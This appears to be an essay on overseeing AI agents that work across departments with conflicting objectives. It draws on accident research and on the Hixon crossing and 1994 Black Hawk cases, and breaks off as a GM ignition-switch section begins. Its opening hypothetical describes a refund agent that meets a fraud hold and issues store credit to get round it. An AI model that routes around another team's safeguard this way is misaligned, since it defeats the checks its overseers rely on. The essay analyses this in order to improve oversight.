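# Oversight of AI agents that act across departments with conflicting objectives

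## How accidents build up between departments, and where AI agents come in

Companies and public bodies divide their work among departments, each with its own aims, records and rules. An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that carries out tasks using tools such as databases and payment systems. A single agent can do work that belongs to several departments. Overseeing such an agent means deciding who may approve its actions, who monitors it and who can stop it. Since the 1970s, sociologists and psychologists have studied accidents in which most people did roughly their own jobs while danger built up in the gaps between those jobs. Researchers have recently begun to apply that work to AI.

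Suppose an online retailer puts an agent in charge of refunds. Customer service wants complaints settled fast, because head office judges it on waiting times. Finance wants low losses. The fraud team places holds on suspicious accounts and wants no money paid out until an investigator has reviewed the case. Compliance has to ensure that customers with the same complaint get the same treatment. These objectives conflict, so no single action can satisfy all four departments. When people handled refunds, they dealt with these conflicts by waiting, calling a colleague or passing the file on.

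A customer writes that a £180 coffee machine never arrived. The agent looks up the order, reads the courier's record and tries to refund the card. The payment system returns an error because the fraud team has put a hold on the account. But months earlier, customer service gave the agent permission to issue store credit for small apologies. The agent issues £180 in credit, writes to the customer and closes the complaint, all in under a minute.

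Afterwards, customer service has a complaint closed in record time, and finance has one store credit too small for anyone to query. The fraud team's hold is still in place, and its screen shows no payment. Customers who complain twice may now be getting credit while those who complain once about the same problem wait, but compliance would not see this because its monthly sample covers only card refunds. No department has seen anyone break a rule, even though the retailer has paid out on an account that its own fraud team had frozen. The next time this happens, the records will again show nothing wrong.

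### How an agent gets across a boundary

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as software that runs in a loop. A language model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out using a tool, and the result becomes input for the next plan. The study calls the part that runs the loop the harness, and the part that supplies tools and memory the scaffold. Software without such a loop, such as a program that drafts one reply for a clerk to send, does not count as an agent. The study adds that words like "plan" describe a pattern in the software's output and do not imply human-like intent. Likewise, the refund agent had no wish to get round the fraud team. It received the error message as input and planned to use store credit instead. Agents are more useful than online forms because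 they can try another route when the first one fails.

An agent's permissions are the systems and actions it is technically able to use, and they limit what it can try. A clerk who can issue store credit would probably also know, from training or from talking to coworkers, that nobody issues it on a frozen account. An agent given the same permission doesn't get that knowledge with it. A harness can include approval checkpoints, where the loop halts until a person agrees, but a department will tend to put them on the actions it already worries about. The fraud team had guarded card payments but had no reason to think about store credit, which it may not have known the agent could issue.

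A departmental boundary is the point where responsibility for a piece of work passes from one unit to another. When people hand work over, they usually leave a record, such as a form or a queue entry, and someone in the receiving department has to take the work on. In a single run, an agent acts in both departments within seconds without anyone taking the work on, and each department's log contains only its own part of the run.

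Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common governance the interacting agents share. Their first tier, singular governance, covers systems in which one organization governs every agent and can act on the whole system. The later tiers cover agents that meet under rules agreed between organizations, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. A refund agent inside one retailer belongs in the first tier, though Reid and colleagues describe governing even a single agent as an unsolved problem. Their scheme treats each organization as one unit, but accident research gives a reason to look inside it. An organization can have full control of a piece of work on paper while the knowledge it needs to use that control is split between separate offices.

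### Turner's account of how disasters develop

The sociologist Barry Turner gave the first full account of how such accidents build up. He examined the public inquiries into three major disasters in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), then published the book *Man-Made Disasters* in 1978. According to *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008), his theory drew on 84 accident reports that the British government had published over eleven years. Turner concluded that such disasters are failures of foresight that develop slowly inside organizations while people miss or misread the warnings.

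Turner described disasters as developing in stages, which *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, sets out in order. In the first stage, a notionally normal state, people share beliefs about the world and its hazards and take precautions to match. During the incubation period that follows, events at odds with those beliefs accumulate, unnoticed or misunderstood. A precipitating event then reveals the accumulated trouble and exposes a gap in defences that everyone had thought secure. The onset of the disaster follows immediately, at a speed and on a scale that vary from case to case. Rescue and salvage force a quick, improvised change in how people understand the situation. Finally, in a slower cultural readjustment, often through a public inquiry, new beliefs and precautions replace those that failed.

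Turner concentrated on the incubation period and spent little time on the final mistake because, he argued, one person's error can rarely wreck something that people believed to be safe. To do that, the person needs time and the unwitting help of a large organization's resources. Where years of trouble have built up, "the nature of the last error is relatively unimportant". He also saw that an orderly organization carries out a mistake as methodically as it does its work. An error introduced near the centre grows as it passes down the hierarchy, and he called the result an "anti-task". The refund agent would carry out anti-tasks very efficiently, since it would repeat the store-credit route on every frozen account it met.

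Turner sorted the unnoticed events of the incubation period into four classes. In the first, rigid assumptions mislead people, a lesser problem distracts them from a greater one, or insiders dismiss complaints from outsiders. In the second, the information exists but people cannot handle it, because the job is complicated, the useful facts are buried among useless ones, or strangers are involved. In the third, precautions are out of date or people do not know about them, so breaches draw no comment. The fourth is a reluctance to fear the worst, which leads people to play down a danger as it grows.

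### Hixon, 6 January 1968

One of the three disasters in Turner's 1976 paper happened at a level crossing in Staffordshire. Brian Gibbens, a barrister, wrote the Ministry of Transport's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the Accident at Hixon Level Crossing* (1968) after hearing 63 witnesses over 41 days. Much of his questioning was about what each organization had known and when, so the report is unusually good evidence on divided responsibility.

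From 1845 the law required gates and a keeper at every public crossing. At most busy crossings a mechanism linked the gates to the railway signals, so no train could get a clear signal until the gates had closed the road. The public came to believe that all crossings worked this way, though in 1966 more than 500 gated crossings did not. By the 1950s the keepers' wages had become expensive for the railway, and road traffic was waiting three or four minutes for each passenger train. The railway wanted to save money and the ministry wanted to keep cars moving. The chief inspecting officer of railways admitted in 1956 that on safety alone he would have been content to leave things as they were. The automatic half-barrier, which officials had studied in France and Holland, reduced both the wage bill and the delays to road traffic. British Railways installed its first in 1961 and had 205 by the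 end of 1967.

At Hixon, an approaching train struck a treadle beside the track 1,000 yards before the crossing. Red lights flashed and bells rang for eight seconds, then two half-barriers took another eight seconds to come down. The fastest permitted train would reach the crossing eight seconds later, 24 seconds after striking the treadle. A 400-ton train at the line's top speed of 85 miles an hour needed 1,520 yards to stop, so once the lights began to flash, even a signal linked to the barriers could not have kept a fast train off the crossing. The designers had kept the warning short so that motorists would have no time to weave round the half-barriers. For anything too slow to clear the line in 24 seconds, the system relied on a telephone to the signal box and a notice telling drivers with exceptional or heavy loads to ring before they crossed.

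On the day of the accident, a 148-foot transporter was carrying a 120-ton transformer seven miles from the English Electric works at Stafford to a depot at Hixon, with a police car in front. The load was 16 feet 9 inches high, and a roadside sign gave the headroom under the railway's electric wires as 16 feet 6 inches, so the driver, Brindley Groves, slowed from four miles an hour to two while his crew watched the gap. Gibbens reckoned that the transporter had to move at more than six miles an hour to clear the crossing in 24 seconds. At two miles an hour it needed about a minute. The load was across both tracks when an express from Manchester, carrying some 300 people, struck the treadle. The train was travelling at about 75 miles an hour, fast enough to cover 1,000 yards in roughly 27 seconds. Groves and the driver of the rear tractor both accelerated, which took the rear tractor straight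 into the train's path, and the locomotive hit only the last seven or eight feet of the transformer. Eleven people died and 45 were injured.

Each of the bodies involved had some information. Senior railway officials had known since 1964 that heavy, slow vehicles were a special problem at these crossings. An old rule about traction engines had kept them aware of it, and they had given signalmen written instructions for the telephone calls they expected. They thought the telephone and the notice had dealt with the problem, and they did not write to the haulage firms. When the ministry asked them early in 1967 about a route for heavy loads from the Hixon depot, the engineers who answered were thinking about bridges rather than crossings.

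Two of the ministry's own departments each knew half of the problem. Its Railway Inspectorate approved the crossings and knew about the 24 seconds. Its bridge engineers issued the special orders that the heaviest loads needed for each journey, and they knew how long and slow those loads were. Neither the railway nor the Inspectorate routinely told the bridge engineers where the automatic crossings were, though the engineers knew about the one at Hixon because English Electric had told them. In 1966 the staff who planned routes asked whether a route should carry a caution about automatic crossings, and decided that it should not, since a driver could see the hazard for himself. But a driver could not tell the timing by looking at the barriers. C. P. Scott-Malden, who then ran the ministry's railway side, told Gibbens that the two pieces of knowledge "had to come together in one person's mind",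 and that they never did.

The Staffordshire police had received the ministry's technical requirements for the crossings through the Home Office in 1963 and again in 1966. The 1966 version was written for railway engineers. Its paragraph about telephones and abnormal loads was on the sixth page, and the explanatory note at the front left it out. The Chief Constable read the covering letter and the note. "They are telling us all this, not asking for our opinion," he said in evidence. The two constables in the escort car had joined the division five days earlier and had never been to Hixon. Neither knew the warning time or that there was a telephone. Gibbens accepted that if they had known, they would have made Groves ring.

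The haulier, Robert Wynn and Sons, had come closest to recognising the danger. On 8 November 1966 one of its lorries, carrying a crane, grounded on a new automatic crossing at Leominster. The signalman could not stop the approaching express, and the lorry's driver, James Horton, got clear as the train passed behind him. Eleven days later the firm wrote to British Railways that, if its information was correct, the trains themselves operated the barriers, an express would arrive within seven to ten seconds, and nobody could warn the train's driver.

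An assistant general manager of the railway replied to the haulier's letter that the ministry had approved the design, that the railway had considered stalled vehicles and thought the risk too remote to matter, and that "the hazard was of your firm's making". He did not mention the telephone. Gibbens called the reply arrogant, and judged that if it had explained the telephone, the Hixon collision would in all probability not have happened. The tone annoyed the haulier's directors, and they let the matter drop. They told their drivers nothing, although they knew that their largest loads took about a minute to cross a railway. "The penny did not drop," Percy Wynn said. Gibbens laid the principal fault on the firm, but the letters still give the clearest brief illustration of how the accident happened. The haulier had raised the short warning and the railway knew what a driver had to do about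 it, but neither side had put the two facts together when the correspondence ended.

Turner's four classes fit this record closely. Officials had assumed that all road traffic was alike, and set the timing by how long a car needs to stop from 60 miles an hour. The motorist who weaves round the barriers was their decoy, a problem that drew attention away from other dangers. The overhead wires were a decoy for Groves, because his care over them slowed him to walking pace on the track. The Leominster letter was an outsider's complaint. The requirements sent to the police show the difficulty of handling information, and both the crew and the constables were strangers to the place. Precautions were also out of date. The railway's rule was written with traction engines in mind, and the current Highway Code dated from 1959, before Britain had any automatic crossings. The ministry was also reluctant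 to fear the worst, and kept its publicity calm so that the public would not come to think of the crossings as dangerous.

The readjustment was quick once it began. Three days after the collision, Wynn's started putting a note on every route sheet that required either the driver or the police escort to call the signal box. The ministry added the call to its special orders. Gibbens recommended that every order list each automatic crossing on the route, and that the warning be lengthened from 24 seconds to 32. He considered having a railway employee meet each load at the crossing but advised against it for the time being, partly because he wanted no doubt about whose job it was to make the call. Wynn's note had left that unclear by allowing either of two people to do it. In July the minister, Richard Marsh, told the House of Commons that the haulier, the police, the railway and his own ministry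 each bore some responsibility (Hansard, 1968).

### Latent conditions, normal accidents and structural secrecy

Later writers gave parts of this pattern names that are now in common use. The psychologist James Reason separated active failures, the mistakes of people doing the work directly, from latent conditions, the weaknesses that earlier decisions have left in the system. His examples of latent conditions include poor design, gaps in supervision, unworkable procedures and clumsy automation. He compared them to germs that a body carries for years without falling ill. The weaknesses can remain in a system without causing an accident until they combine with local circumstances and somebody's error. Groves's failure to ring was an active failure, while the 1966 decision to leave crossings out of the cautions was a latent condition, as is the refund agent's store-credit permission. Reason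 thought his idea was consistent with Turner's incubation period. Scott Snook's practical drift, the slow separation of what units do from the procedures meant to coordinate them, is a related idea.

The American sociologist Charles Perrow traced accidents to features of the technology in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. As Choo summarizes the argument, separate small failures in an interactively complex system can combine in ways that nobody expected or can understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one failure sets off the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow held that in systems with both properties, such as nuclear power and chemical plants, major accidents are rare but unavoidable, and in that sense normal. Choo contrasts these systems with a large university, where students and staff interact in many unexpected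 ways, but a strike seldom shuts the university down because someone can reschedule the classes.

Hixon was very tightly coupled, with 24 seconds and no slack, but it was hardly complex. One of the barristers said that anyone with a pencil, some paper and elementary mathematics could have worked out the danger. That would make it an ordinary preventable failure by Perrow's standard. He thought most accidents were of that kind, with true system accidents a substantial minority. An agent makes work between departments both more complex and more tightly coupled, which is the dangerous combination. It brings together tools that different departments set up without considering each other, and it removes the waiting time in which someone in the fraud team might have made a phone call. An approval checkpoint restores some of that time.

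Turner and Perrow were never close, and in a letter reproduced in *Barry Turner*, Perrow wrote that Turner's work was strongest on culture, while his own concern was structure and a small set of very risky systems. Perrow thought the trouble lay in how the parts of a system connect, and that better training or more care would not remove it. Turner studied how beliefs and information develop over time, and thought people could keep improving their foresight, though luck would always matter. The second edition of *Man-Made Disasters*, which Nick Pidgeon completed after Turner's death, objects that Perrow's concepts of complexity and coupling are hard to use in practice and may not be independent of each other, and that his original account is too deterministic.

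The disagreement affects how an agent should be managed. If the danger comes from the connections, the retailer should cut the agent's permissions or slow it down, regardless of who oversees it. If the danger comes from scattered knowledge, the retailer needs someone who learns about both the fraud hold and the store credit and has the authority to act. The retailer can do both, but only the second remedy depends mainly on who the overseer is. The Hixon collision supports Turner's explanation, because one telephone call would have prevented it without any change to the technology.

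Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, coined the term structural secrecy for the way the division of labour hides information even though nobody intends to hide it. Specialists pass on summaries, documents go through fixed channels, and people outside a unit cannot judge what the unit leaves out. Vaughan found that Turner's points about knowledge and information applied to NASA, and traced the problems to the agency's structure and procedures, competitive pressure and its relations with regulators. Hixon is a clear example of structural secrecy. The Home Office sent the crossing requirements on to the police without picking out the parts that mattered to them, because civil servants did not interfere with another department's paper.

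Sometimes a warning reaches the people who need to act, but the organization's structure still prevents a response. Choo gives the example of the shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on its return to Earth in 2003 after insulating foam struck its wing at launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers and managers made three requests for pictures of the damage. The mission's managers cancelled all three, in part because they had not come through the proper channels.

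Turner's theory is about information, but he also wrote about power. Powerful groups can specify which hazards they recognize and which precautions they think necessary, and others may see the situation differently. The railway's answer to Wynn's relied on an official definition of the hazard, in which the crossing was safe because the ministry had approved it and the fault lay with the lorry. In the retailer, the department whose figures the board reads every Monday will probably have the most say over what the agent may do.

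### Hindsight, and the cases nobody investigates

This analysis works backwards from an accident. Counsel for the ministry said in his opening statement at the inquiry that hindsight is a poor measure of what people could have been expected to foresee. Gibbens took the point seriously, and figures in the Ministry of Transport report lend it some support. In 1967, loads under special orders travelled about 30,000 miles on British roads, out of an estimated 100 billion vehicle miles. Most of these loads moved at around ten miles an hour, fast enough to get over an automatic crossing in time. Accidents at automatic crossings had caused three casualties between 1961 and 1967, while nearly 8,000 people died on the roads in 1966 alone. An official with many risks to consider could reasonably have given this one low priority. Turner also warned against judging decision-makers harshly in light of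 what happened later.

A defender of his approach can answer that much of the Hixon evidence does not depend on hindsight. The Leominster letters are dated more than a year before the collision, and the signalmen's instructions and the routing decision date from the same year or earlier. People had asked the right question and answered it badly. Still, hindsight can make a warning seem stronger than it was, and the letters don't show how many similar complaints the same offices had received about hazards that never caused an accident.

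The more serious objection is about selection. Perrow described accident investigations as "left censored" because they examine the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. In the two months before the collision at Hixon, six abnormal loads went over the automatic crossing safely. On one of those journeys the driver had the escorting constable ring the signalman, but only to ask about the wires. Knowledge was just as scattered during the safe crossings as during the fatal one, but only the fatal one led a barrister to spend 41 days investigating. Someone who reads only inquiry reports cannot tell how often divided responsibility ends in disaster, or whether organizations that divide it less do any better.

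This objection can be answered only in part. Turner's main claim was about how disasters develop, so failures were the right thing for him to study. Near misses also offer some comparison, since Leominster had most of the same conditions as Hixon but a different outcome. The second edition of his book also takes account of research on high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations with few accidents. But none of this provides an accident rate. A company can learn from accident cases where trouble between departments is likely to go unnoticed, but the cases alone can't show that one form of oversight prevents more of it than another. Any argument about AI agents based on these cases has the same weakness.

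Perrow, crediting the idea to Turner, made a related complaint that investigations turn an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one, which can get in the way of learning. After Hixon, the well-structured problem was heavy loads at automatic crossings, which the telephone rule addressed. The messier problem was that two departments of one ministry could each deal with half of a hazard for years. Gibbens doubted that anyone could cure that completely without an endless increase in paperwork. One of his witnesses said that in large administrations something is likely to "fall between the interstices of the administrative net".

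### Three ways to arrange oversight

One way a retailer could try to catch the store-credit payment is to give the agent a single owner, a named person who answers for everything the agent does, whichever department it affects. If that person works in customer service, she still has to answer for the money paid out despite the fraud team's hold.

It could rely on shared review, in which several departments or reviewers approve or monitor the agent together. Finance, fraud and compliance would each have to agree before the agent was allowed to issue credit, or would all read the same log of its actions afterwards.

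Or the organization could set up a separate authority, a person or body outside the departments that benefit from the work, with the power to refuse or stop that work on safety grounds. It could withdraw the store-credit permission even on a Friday afternoon when complaints are piling up and customer service objects. An organization can also combine these arrangements, for example by requiring a single owner to get other departments' agreement, or by letting a separate authority overrule the owner.

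Hixon had something like each of them on paper. The special order left the haulier, Wynn's, responsible for the journey, including checking an unfamiliar route in advance, but Wynn's never found out about the telephone. The ministry consulted the police, the highway authority and the railway about the route, and representatives of all three had met at the site before the crossing opened, but the bodies that commented each looked to their own concerns. The Railway Inspectorate could refuse a crossing and sometimes did, although it belonged to a ministry that wanted quicker roads. The inspecting officer who held the site meeting did not ask about the depots on the airfield, which he could have seen from where he stood.

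## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown: shared control that left a gap

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, killing all 26 people aboard. Unlike the lorry and the train at Hixon, the US aircraft were all under one commander and were being watched by a radar plane. According to TWZ's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*, no other friendly-fire incident involving US military aircraft since the Cold War has killed as many people.

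The aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which a coalition set up in 1991 to protect Kurds in northern Iraq. The coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. Air Force fighters patrolled the zone from Incirlik in Turkey. The Army's helicopters flew from another Turkish base, carrying people and supplies to Zakhu, a village just inside Iraq, and sometimes to Kurdish towns farther in. The Air Force planned its flights a day ahead, but the Army had to adjust its plans as needs on the ground changed.

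The radar plane, an AWACS, was supposed to track both. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), lists the plane's duties, which included controlling coalition aircraft on their way to and from the zone, warning them of threats inside it and identifying unknown aircraft. GAO reviewed the military's investigations at the request of Congress.

### Orders, radios and codes

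The operation had many rules to stop its aircraft from attacking each other. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes them in *Engineering a Safer World*. A standing order kept every aircraft out of the zone until fighters had searched it. But the helicopters went to Zakhu so often that they had an official exemption, and nobody told the fighter pilots. The daily flight order listed the Black Hawks, but gave their departure times only "as required". The one-page schedule that pilots strapped to their knees left them out and showed the F-15s as the first flight of the day.

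The helicopters and the F-15s also could not talk to each other by radio. Aircraft were supposed to change frequency when they entered the zone, but the helicopters stayed on the en route frequency. Changing would not have let them talk to the F-15s, whose radios hopped between frequencies to defeat jamming. Fighter pilots had orders to turn hopping off for certain types of aircraft, but the Black Hawk was not one of them. One of the two helicopters carried a compatible radio, but the Air Force side had refused to give the Army the codes needed to synchronize it because not all the Army's helicopters had that model.

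Each aircraft also carried a transponder, a device that answers an electronic query with a code identifying the aircraft as friendly. That day the general code was 42 outside the zone and 52 inside. Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely kept using the outside code after crossing the border, and that nobody had told them this was wrong.

Aboard the AWACS, an en route controller handled aircraft travelling to and from the zone, and a second controller handled those inside it. A senior director supervised both. A separate surveillance section tracked unknown aircraft, and a mission crew commander led the whole team. An Air Force major, the Airborne Command Element, flew with them and represented the commanders on the ground.

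### Seven minutes

The helicopters entered the zone about an hour before the fighters, reported to the AWACS and landed at Zakhu. Half an hour later they called again to say they were going from "Whiskey" to "Lima". Lima was Irbil, a town deep inside the zone. The en route controller did not recognize the name or look it up.

As the helicopters flew into the mountains, their radar and transponder signals faded. The AWACS computer kept moving their symbol at the last known speed and heading. A surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen, pointing to where the helicopters had last appeared. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared automatically after 60 seconds. The lead F-15 pilot then checked in with the command officer, who told him nothing had changed since his briefing.

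The F-15s entered the zone at 10:20. A minute later the en route controller removed the helicopters' symbol, the last visible reminder that they were there. A minute after that, the lead pilot picked up a slow, low-flying contact on his radar and queried its transponder, but got no friendly answer. He reported the contact to the AWACS, and the controller for the zone replied "Clean there", meaning that his screen showed nothing. Three minutes later the pilot reported it again and the controller answered "Hits there". If he had identified the contact as friendly, he would have said "Paint there". By then the AWACS was receiving friendly transponder signals from the helicopters.

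The lead pilot flew past the helicopters to look at them, travelling at over 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side and 300 feet above. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them resemble the Russian-built Hinds that Iraq flew, and none of the pilots' training pictures showed Black Hawks with these tanks. He reported two Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman said "Tally two", and later testified that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. Each pilot fired one missile. The shootdown came about seven minutes after the first radar contact.

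### How each controller could leave the helicopters to another

The en route controller was supposed to hand an aircraft over to the zone's controller once it entered the zone. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (2002), describe how crews had stopped doing this for helicopters. Most helicopter flights stayed near the border and spent little time in the zone, so handing them over and back probably seemed a waste of effort. The en route controller kept the Black Hawks, believing they were still close to the border. The zone's controller had never received them and was not following their course.

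After the accident, the surveillance section said it was responsible only for the area south of the 36th parallel. The other controllers thought the section had to identify unknown aircraft wherever they appeared, and Air Force regulations supported that view for the no-fly zone. At his court-martial, the senior director argued that his screen had not shown the helicopters as friendly. He explained that the crew had deleted the helicopters' symbol because commanders on the ground were seeing the same picture, and the crew did not want to send them a position that might be wrong.

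The command officer assumed that the Black Hawks had landed near the border. He testified that "only as a courtesy does the AWACS track Eagle Flight", the helicopter unit. He said of the symbols on his radar screen, "I have no idea what those little blips mean." He expected the fighter pilots to ask him before they attacked anything.

The operation had also put experienced staff on board, because this was the crew's first day working together. This "shadow crew" was there to answer questions and explain how things were really done in the zone. During the encounter, one of them was taking a break in the galley, and another had gone to the rest area, where he read a book and took a nap.

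Psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility when people feel less obliged to act because others could act instead. This may explain the shadow crew's inaction, since they could reasonably think that a full team was already at work. The controllers seem more likely to have misunderstood their duties, each sincerely believing that the job belonged to someone else. The testimony isn't enough to settle which explanation is right, because most of these officers were facing possible charges and had good reason to describe their duties narrowly. The difference matters because a clear list of duties would correct a misunderstanding but would do less for someone who knows the duty is shared and relaxes because of it.

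### Snook's practical drift

Scott Snook, an Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organizational behaviour, had been a victim of friendly fire. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), he explained the shootdown separately at the level of individuals, groups and organizations, then used the idea of practical drift to connect those accounts. His publisher, Princeton University Press, describes practical drift as the slow departure of practice from written procedure.

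The process begins before an operation, when planners write rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends on every other at once. They can't know the local conditions, so they make the rules strict and apply them to everyone. When the work starts, the units find that they rarely depend on each other, and the rules seem slow and badly suited to an ordinary day.

People in each unit adjust how they work in their own way. When a shortcut saves time and nothing goes wrong, newcomers learn it as the normal way to do the job. These changes are sensible from each unit's point of view. The units' habits can drift apart for years, because nothing tests whether they still fit together as long as the units don't depend on each other.

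Then events bring the units together again. Each has drifted from the written rules but assumes the others still follow them, because those rules are all it knows about the others' work. In Snook's theory, this is when the accident happens. In Charles Perrow's terms, a loosely coupled system has suddenly become tightly coupled, while its people still work by habits suited to loose coupling.

The handover of helicopters follows this pattern closely. Keeping the helicopters with the en route controller did no harm while they stayed near the border. On 14 April they flew deep into the zone just as the fighters arrived to search it. The F-15 pilots relied on the written rule that nobody would be in the zone before them, and the helicopter pilots thought that the AWACS was tracking their flight. By then the operation had gone more than 1,000 days and 50,000 flight hours without a major accident,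 a long incubation period in Turner's sense.

Helicopter pilots testified that in October 1993 they had complained about fighters locking radar onto them too often. They said they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighters, but they got new radios only after the shootdown. Their testimony appears in a book about the case by Joan Piper, whose daughter was among the officers killed. Leveson and her co-authors draw on that book.

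Practical drift could happen around an AI agent in much the same way. The retailer's customer service department may have stopped checking for fraud holds before giving small credits, which would have been harmless while credits stayed small and staff knew the awkward accounts. The refund agent's switch to store credit would make the two departments depend on each other again, and they would have no more warning than the F-15 pilots had.

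### Leveson's objection

Leveson treats an accident as a failure to enforce limits on behaviour, and looks for that failure at every level, from the equipment up to the senior command. A controller at any level, whether a person or a machine, needs a workable rule for acting, an accurate picture of what it controls, and feedback to keep that picture up to date. Two controllers who share a task must also coordinate. Leveson then asks which of these requirements was not met, and why the level above allowed it.

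Leveson accepts that practice drifted. She and her colleagues describe the handover as a move towards efficiency that was safe until the helicopters did something unusual. But they count the drift as a failure of the levels above, which had no system for checking whether local changes were still safe. Snook attributes the drift to ordinary people adapting sensibly to their work, and so thinks any organization should expect it. Leveson's approach gives managers a more definite job, which is to find out how people actually work and to intervene when a shortcut removes a protection.

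Snook and Leveson also disagree about particular facts. Snook attributed the missed handover partly to a broken computer terminal, which had separated two controllers who normally sat side by side. Leveson and colleagues reply that crews kept helicopters with the en route controller even when the two sat together. The controllers might have talked more if they had been side by side, but nobody can know whether they would have mentioned the Black Hawks. Snook links the pilots' haste to defensive reactions that fighter pilots practise until they are automatic, and to the rare chance of combat in peacetime. Leveson regards any account of the pilots' motives as speculation, especially since their stories changed once they faced charges. Her only firm claim on this point is that the situation was no emergency, because slow helicopters could not have escaped two supersonic jets.

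Leveson's argument about the handover is stronger, and her point extends to several other gaps. The helicopters' exemption from the search rule was official. The overall commander testified that his staff had presented the separate radio frequency to him as a safety measure. Nobody had written a procedure for handling helicopters inside the zone, so the controllers had no procedure to drift from. Practical drift explains why sensible people stopped handing helicopters over, but not why the commanders approved incompatible arrangements.

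These faults came from changing an existing structure without repairing it, rather than from merging two older ones. When the mission changed in September 1991, the operation lost the post responsible for communication between the Army and Air Force sides. Nobody took over its duties, and in 1994 investigators found no sign that anyone had updated the operations plan. By the time of the accident, the helicopter unit had not sent anyone to the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

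### What the investigators disputed

The Air Force's accident board took testimony from 137 witnesses in six weeks. Its president blamed a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the top and ended with the pilots misidentifying the helicopters. GAO accepted that conclusion but found three faults in the board's account.

Pilots who intercepted an unidentified aircraft had to tell the command officer aboard the AWACS, a rule that officials said was meant to slow events down. The F-15 pilots did not do so, and the board left this failure out of its report. Its legal adviser explained that the command officer already knew about the intercept, and that the pilots had reason to think he was listening. The board thus excused the pilots because someone else probably had the information, the same assumption that had proved wrong during the shootdown.

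The board had also cited a former air commander's testimony that the command officer "had no decision-making authority". GAO found that the command officer could stop an attack, and that better-informed witnesses had told the board so. About a week before the shootdown, an officer in that post had ordered F-15 pilots to break off from an Iraqi aircraft because it was outside the zone and might be bait for a trap. The pilots ignored several calls before obeying. That evening, some of them asked whether the officer was a "combat player". The director of air operations backed him and told the F-15 unit's representative that the command officer's word was final. The board did not know about this instruction.

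The third dispute was over the transponder code. The board president said the F-15s got no friendly answer because the helicopters were using the wrong code. An Air Force analysis later found that, with the settings the pilots described, the F-15s should have received an answer whatever the code. Nobody has established why they did not, or why a second, more secure type of query gave a friendly reply for about a second and then failed.

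GAO could not say whether a call to the command officer would have saved the helicopters. Its inquiry was also limited because the Defense Department refused to let it interview the officers who had handled the disciplinary cases. Two Air Force commands decided those cases, one for the AWACS side and one for the pilots and the operation's leaders. Of 14 officers investigated, only the senior director faced a court-martial, which acquitted him. Ten others received letters ranging from reprimand to counselling, and three received no penalty. An official familiar with the investigation counted more than 130 mistakes.

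### Shared monitoring and a single commander

The shootdown is weak evidence that shared monitoring fails, because the AWACS crew was poorly prepared. Four of its members had access to electronic signs of friendly aircraft near the F-15s' contact, and none of them warned the pilots. But the mission crew commander had flown only once in three months and was not currently qualified. The crew had done one of its two required simulator sessions, and that session had people missing, used old maps and left Black Hawks off the list of friendly aircraft.

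The board president found that AWACS crews in general did not routinely monitor the helicopters or tell other aircraft about them, so the weakness predated this crew, although a better crew might have caught the mistake. More people watching would not have helped much if they all thought helicopters were outside their job. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on system safety, argues that the most effective protections remove a hazard or make it much less likely by means other than redundancy, for example by reducing unnecessary complexity.

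The operation also had a single responsible commander, at least on the American side. Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington shared command of the coalition force with a Turkish officer, but he held operational control of both the US Army and Air Force units, so he could assign their tasks and give them orders. Leveson and colleagues describe him as ultimately responsible for coordinating the aircraft with the helicopters. He flew as a passenger on the Black Hawks, and the AWACS seemed to him to be monitoring the flights properly. He was also an F-16 pilot and went to that squadron's briefings, where he saw the helicopters' schedule among the pilots' papers.

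Pilkington checked the arrangements in person and wrongly concluded that every squadron received the schedule. He had checked only the F-16 squadron, whose leader had made a special effort to get the schedule because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15s did not usually fly that low, and their leader had not asked for it.

Pilkington's authority also had limits. He had noticed that nobody on his staff flew F-15s and had asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot, but the general who controlled those posts said he could not spare one. Below Pilkington, the officer titled air commander also commanded two wings, so the director of operations did the job in practice. The helicopter and fighter chains of command met only at Pilkington's level, which was too high for anyone to compare their plans every morning. The case is therefore strong evidence that naming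 a senior person is not enough to solve the problem, but weaker evidence against an owner who is close to the work.

Neither the AWACS crew nor the commander could see that the two services were following different rules about who might be in the zone. The AWACS screens did not always show the aircraft, and they did not show what the F-15 pilots believed. Pilkington knew about the helicopters' flights but not about the gap in the F-15 pilots' papers. To find it, someone would have had to compare the helicopters' plans with the page on an F-15 pilot's knee. The power to stop an attack did not make up for this. The officer who intervened a week earlier had known something the pilots did not, but the officer on duty on 14 April, who had the same power, believed the helicopters were somewhere else.

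The commanders began making changes within a day. They put helicopter flight times in the daily order, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters and painted white stripes on the helicopters' rotor blades. They made one colonel the full-time air commander. An F-15 pilot also joined the staff, which the assistant director of operations said "paid big dividends". Because the operation made these changes at nearly the same time, no one can use its later record to separate the effect of a full-time commander from that of a better flight schedule.

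## The General Motors ignition switch: committees without an owner

General Motors (GM) had more than nine years to deal with a weak ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several related small cars, whereas the AWACS crew had about seven minutes to notice the helicopters. GM's engineers had a file on the Cobalt's switch by 19 November 2004, but the company did not begin its recall until 7 February 2014. In between, engineers, safety investigators, lawyers and a series of committees each handled part of the problem.

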